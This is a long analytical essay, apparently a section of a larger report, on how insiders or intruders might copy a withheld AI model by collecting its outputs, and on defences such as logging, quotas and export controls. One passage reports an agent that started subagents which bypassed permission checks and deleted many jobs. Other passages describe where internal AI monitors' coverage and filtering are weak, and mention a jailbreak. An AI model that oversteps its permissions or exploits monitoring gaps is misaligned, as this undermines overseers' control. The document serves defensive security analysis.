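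A near-copy is worth less the longer it takes to make. If collecting the outputs and training the student took six months, the student would resemble the teacher as it was half a year earlier, and public models might have caught up by then. Copying a single skill takes less time. The 15,600 GPU-hours of training estimated above would take about ten days on 64 GPUs, and training on 10,000 transcripts would take far less.

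## Has anyone reached a withheld model without permission?

In April 2026, people used Claude Mythos Preview without permission while Anthropic was restricting it to chosen partners. The press reported one episode that month, and Anthropic disclosed one in its August risk report. Both accounts involve contractors and may describe the same incident, but they differ in several details.

### What the press reported in April

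*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays the first report, which Bloomberg published on 21 April. A handful of people in a private group on Discord, a messaging service, had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where to find the model, helped by information that hackers had taken earlier from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its report.

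According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group used the credentials of a member whose employer evaluates Anthropic's models. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) adds that the group existed to gather intelligence on unreleased models, and that it gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. These are good evidence that the group had access. There is weaker evidence about what it did with the model, because the claims that it acted out of curiosity and didn't use the model for hacking come from the group's side. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no sign that the access extended beyond one vendor's systems or affected its own core systems.

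### What Anthropic disclosed in August

The Next Web also summarises Anthropic's later account. After an outside tip in April, the company confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors, firms whose workers rate and correct model answers, had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, the credential a program uses to query a model. They then used models outside their assigned work. The flaw stayed open for several weeks, and for roughly two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block requests about biological weapons.

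Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of receiving the tip and closed the flaw the same day. Nobody took model weights, reached customer data or breached the company's core networks. The quick response is to Anthropic's credit, but the contractors had already had the key for weeks before the tip.

### One incident or two?

| | Press reports, April | Anthropic's account, August |
|---|---|---|
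| People involved | A Discord group with one contractor in it | A few contractors |
| Contractor's employer | A firm that evaluates Anthropic's models | Data-labelling vendors |
| Way in | A member's credentials and a guess at the model's location | An API key obtained through a flaw |
| Time with Mythos Preview | 7 April to at least 21 April | About two weeks |
| End of access | Still open when Bloomberg published | Within 90 minutes of Anthropic learning of it |

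Bloomberg's report and the August account could describe the same incident, since the month, the model, the use of a vendor and the length of access all fit. Bloomberg's questions to Anthropic could have been the outside tip. If so, the group should have lost access within 90 minutes of those questions, but Bloomberg reported that the group still had access. The reporters may have last checked before they contacted Anthropic. The August account also doesn't mention outsiders from a chat group, and the flaw it describes was open before Mythos Preview could be reached through it.

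The two accounts seem somewhat more likely to be about one incident than two, since journalists and company staff could easily describe the same events this differently. But neither account refers to the other, so outsiders can't be sure.

### Could two weeks have been enough to copy anything?

Nobody has reported that the Discord group or the contractors used the model's answers to train another model. thezvi writes that he would worry most about distillation in the August case, but offers no evidence that it happened. He notes that Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low, but that judgement concerned biological weapons. A reviewer looking for dangerous biology could overlook thousands of harmless programming sessions.

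Two weeks is long enough in principle to collect 10,000 agent sessions, which came to about eight days of a median OpenAI researcher's use. The contractors would have had to run 714 sessions a day, or one every two minutes around the clock. At 40 requests a session, that is nearly 29,000 requests a day. A researcher with several agents might send that many, but that would be strange for people whose job is rating answers. A few contractors trying out a new model would have collected far less.

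### Why intruders go through vendors

The Discord group and the contractors needed only query access, which can be easier to get through a vendor than through Anthropic itself. Outside firms, not Anthropic, vetted the roughly 50,000 people on its feedback platforms. According to The Next Web, Anthropic concedes in a footnote that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of those firms before April 2026.

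David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access to Mythos Preview, so a leak was bound to happen. That is reasonable for a group of that size. He also concluded that if a random online forum could breach the model, China must already have done so. This doesn't follow, because the forum's members included a contractor, and a foreign government might not have had one.

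Criminals have deliberately tried the same route. In September, Anthropic described a Russian-speaking, financially motivated attacker who broke into an AI vendor, stole its keys to several companies' models, and then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. The attacker's stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The attacker tried more than a dozen ways to reach it, and all failed.

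Stolen keys can work for weeks. Anthropic reports that criminals used one customer's key for about three weeks, and that a political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. These cases involved generally available models, but they show that the two weeks of access to Mythos Preview were not unusually long, and that a stolen key makes the thief's requests look like the owner's.

Another claim about outside testers is much weaker. VPNCentral's *Rumored Claude Oceanus Model Sparks Red-Team Leak Questions* (2026) discusses a June rumour that someone had resold access to an unreleased Claude model from a testing programme. Anthropic has not publicly confirmed the resale and has published nothing about a model called Claude Oceanus.

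### The suspicion about China

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to limit Mythos and the public Fable 5 to American citizens. The order would have barred even Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company withdrew both models entirely. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites an unnamed person who said the order was partly due to a suspicion that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Albergotti points out that China could try to distil the model if it had access.

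The public explanation was different. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it. The jailbreak affected Fable 5. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), the suspicion was that a China-linked group had already used this jailbreak. If so, the group may have used only the public model and not reached a withheld one.

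Albergotti could not establish which organisation was involved, how it got in or how the White House had found out. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak and the order. It had also seen no distillation attempts on the Mythos models by September. The suspicion rests on anonymous sources, and nobody has yet published evidence for it.

### Insiders who took other secrets

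Employees of AI companies have taken secrets before, though the known cases involve documents and code. In the clearest case, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Over about a year from May 2022, he had copied more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of those chips work together. During that time, he was in talks to join one Chinese technology company and was founding another.

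According to the indictment, Google noticed another upload in December 2023, and Ding told the company that he only wanted a record of his own work. Later that month, Google learned from outside the company that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. This led it to search its network records, where it found the earlier uploads. Google had held this evidence for more than a year, but nobody had looked for it.

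In a second case, a civil one, Elon Musk's company xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there. xAI then sued OpenAI. In February 2026 a judge dismissed that complaint because xAI hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI itself had acquired or used the secrets, but allowed xAI to amend it.

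Ding and Li didn't need model outputs for the aims that prosecutors and xAI attribute to them. A competitor can use chip designs and source code immediately, but it can use outputs only if it can train a model on them. Companies also had few withheld models worth copying in 2022 and 2023. Past cases therefore show that insiders will take valuable secrets, but not how often someone would copy a withheld model through its outputs.

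### How trade secret law would treat stolen outputs

Two federal laws would matter most if an employee removed a withheld model's outputs. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes stealing trade secrets a crime punishable by up to 10 years in prison per count, or 15 if the thief knows or intends that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner sue for damages and ask a court to stop further use.

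Information counts as a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and if it is valuable because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. A store of agent sessions full of internal code would probably qualify, but a single answer about how to sort a list would not, because any competent programmer could write it.

The hard case lies between these. An employee might ask the model 10,000 mathematics questions and take the solutions home. A mathematician may be able to work out each solution, but only the whole collection reveals how the model reasons. Courts accept that a collection can be secret even when its parts are not. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, the defendants' program gathered more than 43 million insurance quotes from a website that gave them out free, one at a time. A federal appeals court ruled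 in 2020 that taking enough public quotes could amount to taking the secret database behind them, and in 2024 it upheld a finding against the defendants.

That case resembles distillation, except that the copied quotes reproduced part of Compulife's database, whereas a student model's weights reproduce none of the teacher's. A court would have to decide whether the outputs are themselves trade secrets, or whether training on them counts as using the trade secret in the teacher. No US court appears to have ruled on this for an employee who distilled an employer's model.

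An employee would also have a weaker claim than a customer to be reverse engineering the model, which the law permits. A customer could argue that learning from a product's answers is reverse engineering, but employees of AI companies normally sign confidentiality agreements, and the law treats breaking a duty of secrecy as improper. An employee could still argue that the company hadn't protected its secrets reasonably, for example if it had given thousands of loosely vetted contractors access to the same model.

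The federal law against computer hacking would deter an employee less. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't break that law merely by misusing information they are entitled to obtain. The contractors who exploited a flaw to get a key weren't entitled to access Mythos Preview. But a researcher who queries a model with permission and saves the answers is entitled to obtain them, so a prosecutor would have to rely on trade secret law instead.

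Trade secret law probably deters an employee who hopes to keep working in the American industry. It offers less protection against someone who has already moved abroad, and it comes too late once a student model's weights are public. The owner would also have to prove where the student's training data came from, which could be very difficult without the copied files or a witness.

### Why the lack of confirmed cases means little

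The lack of any publicly confirmed case of insider distillation is reassuring only if such a case would probably have become public. If p is the probability, before considering the lack of reports, that at least one case has happened, and d is the probability that it would be publicly known by now, then the probability that one has happened despite the silence is

P = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

This example uses an invented value of 30% for p. If the public would hear of nine cases in ten, the lack of public reports lowers the probability to about 4%. If the public would hear of only one in ten, the probability falls only to 28%.

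There are several reasons to think d is low. Insider copying is hard to tell from ordinary work, as explained earlier. A company that discovers a theft may prefer to dismiss the employee quietly, and may have no duty to tell anyone. California's SB 53 requires developers to report certain serious incidents to the state, but its security breach category covers unauthorised access to weights that results in death or injury, and doesn't mention outputs.

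The period is also short compared with how long a case can take to become public. Prosecutors charged Ding publicly in March 2024, 22 months after his first uploads. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview in February 2026. If an employee had started saving its answers that month, the public would first hear of it in December 2027, assuming the same delay.

Insider distillation may still be rare, because it is personally risky and training a useful student model alone is difficult. Anthropic has also voluntarily disclosed embarrassing failures, including the contractors' use of Mythos Preview, so it might well have disclosed a theft of outputs if it had found one. But it learned about the contractors only because someone outside the company told it, and if an employee worked alone, there might be nobody outside who knew.

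## Can logging reveal that someone is collecting outputs for training?

Logs can show that someone has collected a large amount of a model's output, but they are much less useful for determining why, because people inside an AI company collect outputs every day for legitimate reasons. Logs also help only if someone reads them, as Google learned from the Linwei Ding case.

### What a useful record contains

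An investigator who suspects someone of collecting training data needs to know who sent the requests, through which tool and for what purpose. They also need to know which version of the model answered, how much text it wrote and where the text went. This invented record covers an hour of work by one researcher's agents.

| Field | Example | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Researcher 1184, through an agent and five subagents | Add up everything one person has obtained |
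| Tool | Coding agent | Compare with other people's use of the same tool |
| Declared purpose | Practice problems for project 31 | Check that the project exists and needs such data |
| Model version | Withheld model, standard safeguards | Concentrate on the most sensitive models |
| Volume | 400 requests, 20 million tokens read, 200,000 written | Find totals that don't fit the purpose |
| Destination | Project 31's shared storage | Notice text that goes somewhere unexpected |

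The most important log field for detecting distillation is probably the destination of the outputs. Suppose two engineers each have the model write 10,000 solutions to programming problems. One saves them in the project's storage, and the other copies them to a personal account. Their requests look the same, and the server that runs the model has no record of where the text went afterwards. The company can tell the two apart only by matching its query log with its file storage and network records.

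The company also has to decide how long to keep these logs. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, because some misuse is visible only across many requests. It caught several attacks that used stolen accounts or keys only by looking at requests over time. But 30 days is short for an insider case. Google found Ding's first uploads about 19 months after he made them, and a 30-day log would no longer have had a record of them. A company could delete the full text after a month and keep the fields in the table for years, since they take up very little space.

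### Why the usual warning signs weaken inside

Developers of public models look for behaviour that ordinary customers rarely show, such as sending thousands of nearly identical prompts, opening hundreds of accounts to ask similar questions, or taking a new account from no use to heavy use overnight.

Developers can also examine what people ask for. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation after answering. Claude follows a hidden instruction to judge whether the request was harmful, what kind of harm was involved and how urgently a person should look. This adds less than 2% to the computation because the conversation is already in the machine's memory. Every night the system groups the flags by organisation, and accounts with several serious flags in one day go to the security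 team. The system's finds included a team trying to extract Claude's hidden reasoning for distillation.

Researchers inside the company show most of these signs in their normal work. They may send the same prompt thousands of times to measure how often a model fails. One person's agents may send similar requests from many places at once. Use can also rise suddenly without wrongdoing. At OpenAI, for example, the median researcher's daily spending roughly quadrupled between August and November.

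To teach Claude to assess conversations for its monitoring system, Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a restricted model, write example assessments and then trained Claude on them. Someone at the company therefore collected a restricted model's outputs to train another model, which is the activity a distillation alarm would be designed to detect.

Copying saved sessions leaves no trace in the query log, so the company also needs a separate record of who opens stored transcripts, how many they open and where they copy them. Even this record would include innocent bulk reading. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) describes a search for models that had reached the internet, and a search like that would open far more transcripts than any theft.

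Inside a company, activity that doesn't fit a person's work is better evidence than a high volume of queries. A contractor paid to rate answers has little reason to request thousands of worked programming solutions, and an engineer has little reason to move a project's data to storage that the project doesn't use. Timing can matter too, as in xAI's allegation that Xuechen Li copied files shortly before leaving for a competitor. These signs don't prove that anyone is training a copy, but they give an investigator reason to ask questions.

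### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that a company has 5,000 users, one of whom is collecting outputs to train a copy. Every month, an automated check examines everyone's use. It flags a collector 90% of the time and an innocent user 1% of the time. The probability that a flagged person is the collector is

P = db / (db + f(1 − b))

Here b is the share of users who are collectors, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. On average the check flags 50 of the 4,999 innocent users and 0.9 collectors, so P, the share of flagged users who are collectors, is 0.9/50.9, or about 1.8%.

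Even this is optimistic, because it assumes there is a collector to find. At the earlier invented risk of one in 10,000 per user per year, a company of this size would have one collector about every two years, so in most months all 50 alarms would be false.

Investigators could still look into 50 alarms a month. Anthropic's researchers already review about 50 flagged agent sessions by hand every week. But if the check ran every working day with the same error rate, it would produce about 12,500 false alarms a year, and staff would probably start dismissing them without much thought.

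The company can rule out many of these alarms by requiring anyone who generates training data to register the project. Suppose registered projects account for 45 of the 50 false alarms. If the collector has no registered project, P rises to 15%. The company could also look for a second signal, such as large data transfers. Suppose 80% of collectors show this signal, compared with only 5% of innocent users.

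| Evidence required | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alarm only | 0.90 | 50 | 1.8% |
| First alarm, no registered project | 0.90 | 5 | 15% |
| First alarm and second signal | 0.72 | 2.5 | 22% |
| All of these | 0.72 | 0.25 | 74% |

Requiring the second signal means the company catches the collector 72% of the time instead of 90%. It may also help much less than the table suggests, because people who generate a lot of data usually have to move it as well. If half of the wrongly flagged users show the second signal, 25 false alarms remain and P is only 2.8%. A good second signal is therefore one that legitimate data generation rarely produces, such as a destination that doesn't match the registered project.

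Anthropic's experience suggests that knowing who sent a request, and why, can remove most false alarms. The Next Web describes how the company had Claude Sonnet 5 search conversations from its contractor platforms for help with biological weapons. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams accounted for 757 of these, and people assigned to provoke harmful answers accounted for all but 62 of the rest, so people's jobs explained 95% of the alarms. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful could have served harmful as well as harmless purposes.

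But an insider who misused an assignment would be among the 95%. Staff read only 30 of those transcripts, chosen at random from the deliberate tests. A company that clears people based on their declared purposes has to check some of those declarations.

Grouping alarms by person works well for customers but poorly for staff. 凤凰网 reports that Claude Fable 5's assessments catch 78% of conversations that break the rules, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. At those rates, a customer who has 200 innocent conversations in a day will trigger about two alarms, while one who breaks the rules in half of 200 conversations will trigger about 79. This difference depends on false alarms being roughly random. A researcher who legitimately generates training data would repeatedly set off a distillation alarm for the same reason, so their alarm count would look like a thief's.

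### How logging has failed

Anthropic searched the contractor conversations because its normal records had an eleven-month gap. The faulty setting that turned off its biological-weapons filters for about 50,000 contractors also stopped the recording of flags across 133 million exchanges, so reviewers never saw conversations that should have been flagged. Anthropic could investigate later only because it had kept the transcripts.

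Anthropic's February 2026 risk report came out in the middle of this period and didn't consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic now thinks it is more likely to have other, similar problems it doesn't know about. It searched these conversations for dangerous biology but hasn't reported searching them for signs of distillation.

*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog yage.ai, draws lessons from the lapse. A company should be able to turn off blocking without turning off logging. It should also make an independent record of each job before the job starts, then compare these records with the results to find gaps. And it should regularly test its monitors with something they ought to catch, because a broken monitor looks the same as one with nothing to detect. To test monitoring for distillation, a member of the security team could collect a batch of outputs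 without telling the people who watch for alarms.

In the other case, an employee whose AI use Anthropic didn't log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start subagents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one subagent deleted many jobs. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a log.

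The company noticed these agents because they broke something. Copying leaves the original files in place and doesn't interrupt any jobs, so the company might not have noticed an employee in the same position who was saving outputs.

### What Anthropic's monitors cover

Anthropic has published more about its internal monitoring than most developers have. As of August, one automated monitor read all the output with reasoning from the most common agent tools. A second monitor, which also read the requests, covered a quarter of potentially consequential actions in common coding tools, 0.2% of other internal traffic that involved tools, and 0.02% of traffic overall.

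These monitors look for misbehaviour by the model. thezvi lists their targets: serious violations of the user's intent, deception, sabotage, weakened security, attempts to reduce oversight, and anything that contributes to the report's main risk scenarios. The list doesn't include people saving good answers for training, and the model would then be doing what its user asked.

Reading more traffic wouldn't solve this on its own. If someone sent 10,000 requests through the traffic that Anthropic samples at 0.2%, the monitor would read about 20, and all of them might be ordinary programming tasks. Counting each person's requests would reveal more and take far less compute than having a model read them.

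The monitors also have a trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. thezvi notes that a second stage of filtering cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but that in two of Anthropic's tests it also discarded most of the real problems. A company could accept this for misbehaviour that a model repeats across many sessions, because it gets many chances to notice, but it might get only one chance to notice an employee copying a folder.

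Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, announced that monitoring now covered most other internal use of agents based on its leading models. The company was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, and had expanded its monitoring of activity on its machines. These changes address the deleted jobs more directly than they address distillation.

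The most relevant plan is "eyes on everything", a goal in Anthropic's public Frontier Safety Roadmap. By 1 January 2027, the company aims to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. One stated reason is to prevent model theft, but the roadmap doesn't mention employees copying a model through its outputs.

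According to a 19 October update to the roadmap, Anthropic now digitally signs all of its internal token traffic. This is part of a project to verify that outputs come from a particular set of weights, and it has already caught one harmless glitch. Signatures could also help show whether a log is complete, if every signed output must have a matching entry, but they don't show where the text went next.

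### Protecting the logs, and the staff in them

Under the earlier assumptions, a company with 1,000 median researchers would store more than 500 billion output tokens a month if it logged the full text of every session. That is more than Nathan Lambert's highest estimate for all three campaigns that Anthropic reported in February. Keeping full logs to catch people who collect outputs may therefore give later collectors a much better target.

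The company can reduce this risk by separating the text from the other fields. Most analysts need only the names, amounts and destinations. The system could require an active case and a second person's approval before an analyst opens the text, and limit how many sessions the analyst can open for each case. The company should also record every time someone reads the log, preferably where the readers can't alter the record.

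A similar separation is possible when partners use a withheld model. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic opened for public testing in November. It detects misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage. If it worked for distillation too, a developer could look for suspicious patterns across its partners without storing all their conversations in one place. The developer would still need partners to tell it which employee sent each request.

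Staff have their own reasons to object to such records, since they may ask a model about an illness, a dispute with a manager or a complaint to a regulator. *Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on Your Claude Chats* (Wilkins, 2026) treats Anthropic's tool for employers to monitor their workers' chats with Claude as workplace surveillance. An employee who fears that managers will read a draft complaint may not write it, and the company or the public could lose a useful warning.

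The law sets some limits on monitoring staff. New York requires private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect the privacy of a worker whose employer had read his messages. One reason was that the Romanian courts hadn't checked whether the employer had told him beforehand how far the monitoring would go.

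Monitoring for distillation can be less intrusive than monitoring for other kinds of misuse. A company can start with how much text people obtain and where they send it, whereas it has to examine what people write to find someone asking about biological weapons. Records of volume and destination reveal little about private matters such as an illness or a complaint, and the company needs to read the text only for the few people it can't otherwise clear.

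### What an outside auditor could check

Outsiders have so far had little opportunity to check a developer's logs. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of the August report for METR. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They describe the review as fairly lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. A review of this kind can find weak arguments but can't establish whether a log is complete.

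The office of US congressman Greg Casar complained in a letter that Anthropic hadn't fully answered its questions about the models that reached outside systems during tests. It wanted to know what period and which models the company's first review of 141,006 test runs had covered, and whether the three incidents it found were the only ones. Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts and put the total at four. An auditor with access to the logs could have checked the scope of the first review directly.

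Such access may now be possible. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reports that Anthropic has given METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems. Anthropic also plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments can support evaluators who work inside AI companies.

An auditor with this access could compare the number of requests the model's servers handled with the number in the query log. If the servers answered 10 million requests in a week and the log contains 9.7 million, the company has to explain the other 300,000. The auditor could pick some entries at random and trace each one to a person, a registered project and a stored file. They could also check who has opened the logs, and whether anyone can switch off recording without setting off an alarm.

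The auditor could test the alarms by arranging mock collections, but would need quite a few to confirm a claimed detection rate. If the company catches nine out of ten, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%, at 95% confidence. Catching 45 out of 50 narrows the range to 78–97%. The auditor can measure the false-alarm rate more easily, because nearly everyone the system flags is innocent.

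Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, recommend that companies consider audits that test whether logging, access controls and monitoring work in daily operation. They expect the results to stay valid longer than those from tests of a model's behaviour, because these systems change more slowly. That may not hold for logs of agents, since OpenAI found that its coding tools changed too fast for its figures to cover all their use.

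Gomez and colleagues also warn that auditors who see more technical information can give better assurance but create a greater security risk. An auditor with access to every transcript could copy them all. They suggest giving different auditors different levels of access, letting them examine sensitive material only in a controlled environment, and limiting how much they can retrieve and for how long.

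An auditor can do most of the work described here, including reconciling request counts, inspecting access records and running mock collections, while reading very little of the model's output. They could then report that the log is complete and that the alarms catch most tests, but they couldn't certify that no copy exists. Someone may have taken outputs before logging began, and the training would happen on machines the auditor can't inspect.

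## Can quotas and limits on what leaves the company stop it?

A company can use logs to see what someone has already collected. A quota, which caps how much a person or tool may query in a given time, slows the collection even if nobody notices it. The company can also cap how many saved outputs a person opens and how much data leaves its network.

| Limit on | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
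|---|---|---|
| Queries per person | Everything one employee obtains, including through agents | Several people acting together |
| Queries per tool | Misuse of a service or its key | Tools whose normal use is already heavy |
| Queries per project | The total for a team and its agents | One member using most of the team's allowance |
| Stored outputs | Bulk copying of saved sessions | New queries |
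| Data leaving the company | Moving a collection outside | Small collections |

A quota per person works only if it includes the tokens used by that person's agents and subagents. Otherwise, each new agent gets its own allowance. A quota per tool suits programs that don't run on behalf of a particular person. If a code-review tool writes 5 million tokens on a busy day, a daily cap of 8 million lets it do its job and limits what a thief could obtain with its key.

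### How long collecting would take

The number of days needed to build a collection is

D = T / (n × r)

Here T is the number of tokens wanted, n is the number of people collecting, and r is the number of tokens each can divert daily. A median OpenAI researcher generates about 24 million output tokens a day, according to the earlier estimate. The table shows what happens if each person diverts a tenth of that, and if one person diverts all of it.

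| People | Tokens diverted per person per day | Days for 200 million tokens | Days for 26 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 million | 83 | 10,833 |
| 1 | 24 million | 8 | 1,083 |
| 10 | 2.4 million | 8 | 1,083 |
| 100 | 2.4 million | 1 | 108 |

The smaller total is enough for about 10,000 agent sessions, and the larger is about the size of MiniMax's campaign. One person diverting 2.4 million tokens a day would need about 43 years of working days to collect the larger total.

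Nobody can divert more than their quota, so the company can use the formula to set it. Suppose the company wants a lone insider to need at least a year, or 250 working days. For a narrow collection of 200 million tokens, it would have to cap everyone at 0.8 million a day, a thirtieth of what the median researcher uses. For a broad collection of 26 billion, it could allow 104 million a day, more than four times the median. Any quota between 24 million and 104 million tokens a day therefore lets the median researcher work normally and prevents one person from making a broad collection within a year, but it still allows a narrow collection in two to eight days.

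A company may not need to delay a copier for a full year, because a copy loses much of its value once public models catch up. If the withheld model is six months ahead, a cap of 1.6 million tokens a day would make the narrow collection take six months. Even that cap is only a fifteenth of the median researcher's use.

These results depend on the estimate of 24 million. Under the least favourable assumptions considered earlier, a median researcher gets only 0.8 million usable tokens a day, and a quota set at normal use would delay even narrow copying by a year. A company can measure its own figure instead of relying on an outsider's estimate.

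### Which users a quota suits

Quotas work best for people who need little from the model. The Next Web's figure of 133 million contractor exchanges in eleven months comes to about 400,000 a day. A quota for the whole platform would have to allow at least that many requests, enough for 10,000 agent sessions of 40 steps each. Someone who controlled the platform's key could therefore collect a narrow dataset in a day without exceeding the quota.

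The average contractor, however, had only about eight exchanges a day, so a cap of 100 a day would inconvenience few of them, although full-time raters might need more. Under that cap, one contractor would need 4,000 days to make 400,000 requests but only 100 days to collect 10,000 single answers. The cap therefore protects long agent sessions much better than short solutions.

Researchers are harder to limit because their needs vary widely and grow quickly. If OpenAI had set a cap in August at four times the median researcher's daily spending, about half its researchers would have reached it by November. The heaviest users would have needed almost ten times as much.

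The company could let people exceed the quota if they give a reason and someone confirms it. If 5% of 1,000 researchers asked, managers would have to review 50 requests a day. This keeps research moving, but the people with the largest exemptions could also collect the most model outputs.

### Limits on saved outputs

A quota on new queries doesn't restrict someone who copies old answers, so the company needs a separate limit on reading saved sessions. An engineer who is fixing an agent might read 20 sessions in a day. A cap of 100 a day would easily allow that, and copying 10,000 sessions would take 100 days.

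Some legitimate work, such as Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, requires millions of sessions. The company could run such searches where it stores the transcripts and return only the matches, so the researcher would never hold a copy of the whole collection. The controlled environments that Gomez and colleagues suggest for auditors would suit researchers too.

### Why limits designed for weights may miss text

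Developers already restrict how fast data can leave the systems that hold their weights. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, published in May 2025, explains that this works because weights are large. A thief who tries to send them out quickly creates an unusual amount of traffic, which security systems can detect and block. Anthropic hopes eventually to lower the permitted rate until a thief would find it very difficult to finish before being caught.

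Text is much smaller than model weights. The table shows how long each transfer would take under a hypothetical limit of 10 gigabytes a day, assuming four bytes per token and one byte per weight.

| What leaves | Amount | Size | Time at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 long worked solutions | 8 million tokens | 0.03 GB | 5 minutes |
| Narrow collection | 200 million tokens | 0.8 GB | 2 hours |
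| Broad collection | 26 billion tokens | 104 GB | 10 days |
| Model weights | 1 trillion weights | 1,000 GB | 100 days |

These sizes are before compression, which might shrink text to a third or a quarter. But they count only what the teacher wrote, and a full agent session, including the text the teacher read, could be 4.5 times as large. The two corrections roughly cancel out.

A limit that delays the theft of weights by more than three months would therefore delay the narrow collection by two hours. To make the narrow collection take 100 days, the company would have to limit outgoing data to 8 megabytes a day, less than the size of a few photographs. Hardly any team could work under such a limit unless it kept nearly all its data inside the company.

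The limit may also be in the wrong place. Anthropic's controls surround the environments that hold the weights, but the model's answers have to leave those environments for staff to read them elsewhere. On the earlier estimate, 1,000 median researchers would receive about 100 gigabytes of text a day, as much as the entire broad collection. The company could protect the weights by sending answers through a separate channel and blocking nearly everything else, but the text would still end up on laptops and shared drives, where it needs its own limit.

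Better protection of the weights may also push thieves towards the model's answers, since someone who can't move terabytes of weights has more reason to collect a gigabyte of text. Anthropic warned of the reverse in its August report, according to ai.rud.is, saying that stealing weights becomes more attractive as defences against distillation and stricter customer checks make other routes harder.

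Even so, the work on outgoing traffic may help protect text. Anthropic says introducing the limits forced it to learn how data flows out of its systems, which made it better at detecting and responding to threats. A company that knows which transfers are normal can set tighter limits on unusual ones.

### Keeping outputs in a secured environment

A stricter arrangement keeps the outputs where the model runs. Researchers connect to an isolated network, read the answers on a remote screen and save files only to storage on that network. Anything that leaves must go through a checkpoint. An insider could still collect outputs inside the network, but would have to get them past the checkpoint to use them elsewhere.

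Some material has to leave or the research would be useless. Test results are the easiest to handle because a table of scores is only a few kilobytes. The checkpoint could automatically let each person export up to one megabyte a day. At that rate, the narrow collection would take 800 days to export, but 1,000 worked solutions would take only 32 days.

Code is harder, since the model may have written most of it and engineers need it for the company's products. Finished code usually leaves out the model's reasoning and failed attempts, so it is less useful for training than a full session. The checkpoint could also rely partly on companies' existing reviews. In its February risk report, Anthropic said that people check code before it enters shared codebases, and that a Claude model looks for mismatches between a change's stated purpose and its effects. But these reviews cover only some research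 code, because researchers don't always add it to the main codebase.

Smaller models are the hardest exports to check. A company may distil a withheld model into a smaller, cheaper one to sell, whose weights then have to leave the company. A reviewer can't tell from the weights what the model learned or which outputs it learned from, so they have to check the training records and confirm that the model is going to the company's own product.

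Large exports should probably need approval from both a colleague on the project and a security analyst. The colleague knows whether the request makes sense but may be too trusting, while the analyst is more independent but may not know whether a project needs 5,000 worked solutions. The company also has to keep the number of requests low, because people stop paying attention when nearly everything they review is harmless. Anthropic found this with employees who approve its coding agents' commands. Even simple attempts to make a malicious command look relevant seemed likely to get past them, and Anthropic thought this was probably because so few commands were malicious.

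Approving exports also takes time. Suppose an experiment takes four hours and a researcher must export the results before planning the next one. They can run two experiments in an eight-hour day if there is no wait, but only one if approval takes four hours. They could avoid the wait by analysing the results inside the secured environment, so it needs good analysis tools. Otherwise, researchers may switch to other models, as happened at OpenAI when it restricted Astra.

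*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting internal models, warns that proposals ignoring such costs will lead to more inertia. It recommends asking a wide range of staff how stricter security would affect the work they want to do, and designing the controls around their answers.

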